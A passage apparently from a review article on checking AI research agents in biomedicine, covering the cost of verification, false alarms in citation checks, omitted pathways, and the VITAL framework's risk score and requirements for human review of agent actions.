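Checks that involve more model calls usually cost more, but storing results in a database outside the conversation can offset some of the added cost. El Agente Fármaco had a lower median model cost than Codex. Plain tool calls were cheaper and faster than both but had a lower average quality score. Most of the 22 tasks were small enough to repeat several times, and Müller and colleagues expect the database to save more when an agent screens thousands of molecules.

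On 109 simple questions, BioResearcher used about 2.6 million tokens, 43 times as many as its underlying model used alone. Its pass rate was 83.5%, compared with 28.5% for the model. These figures cover all its tools and subagents, so they don't show how many tokens the debate between models used.

Even a simple check can raise many false alarms. Jeong's first test of whether citations existed counted papers as missing when lookups hit temporary rate limits, which inflated the count of fabrications more than tenfold. A harness that deleted citations based on that test would have removed good evidence. The corrected test has three outcomes: the record exists, the record doesn't exist, or the lookup failed and needs repeating.

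Missing answers are harder to notice than false ones. BioInsight's dashboard had no unsupported entities but omitted 11% of the pathways. For someone looking for a drug target, a missing pathway might be a bigger problem than a doubtful one clearly labeled as uncertain.

### What does a human reviewer need to see?

In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials. The researchers, mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, reviewed 113 sources, compared existing regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts. They found that existing guidance covers areas such as data quality and change control fairly well, but is less specific about how to reconstruct what an agent did or secure the handoffs between agents.

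VITAL has four layers. A company first defines what the system is for and how risky it is, then sets up controls, such as limits on the tools an agent may use. It then tests the agent's behaviour and documents the evidence. The tests cover planning, tool use, retrieval, coordination between agents and interaction with people, so a correct final answer isn't enough to pass.

The amount of evidence required depends on a risk score:

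R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

The value of A ranges from 1, for retrieving information, to 10, for a system that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers increase the score if an action is hard to undo, has reasons that are hard to inspect, or could affect patients. Burugupalli and colleagues call the values illustrative and expect organisations to adjust them.

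Although VITAL is meant for drug development, the amoxicillin case can show how the score works. A system that recommends a drug and leaves the decision to a doctor has A = 5. If the doctor can easily reject the advice and inspect every search, the first two multipliers are 1. The multiplier for direct patient care is 3, so R is 15, which counts as high risk. A separate rule raises any system involved in direct patient care to at least "very high". The doctor's review doesn't lower this initial rating, because VITAL treats human review as a control that needs testing.

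According to the VITAL framework, review is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, the authority to intervene and time to prevent the harm. The record should show which sources the agents searched, which tools they called, what they passed to each other and where a safeguard intervened. In one of its examples, agents rank hospitals for a trial. One agent reads the trial's requirements correctly and another retrieves each hospital's past recruitment, but the handoff omits the hospitals' current capacity. The resulting ranking looks reasonable, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking cannot tell that capacity was left out.

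Burugupalli and colleagues apply the VITAL framework to four uses in clinical development. These demonstrations don't measure whether reviewers who follow the framework catch more errors. The researchers call for tests of whether different assessors reach the same conclusions.

Complex analyses may need several reviewers with different expertise. The Bioinfoysis team found that a computing expert may confirm that code runs without knowing whether it compares the right groups, and a biologist may see a flaw in the design but be unable to reproduce the calculation.
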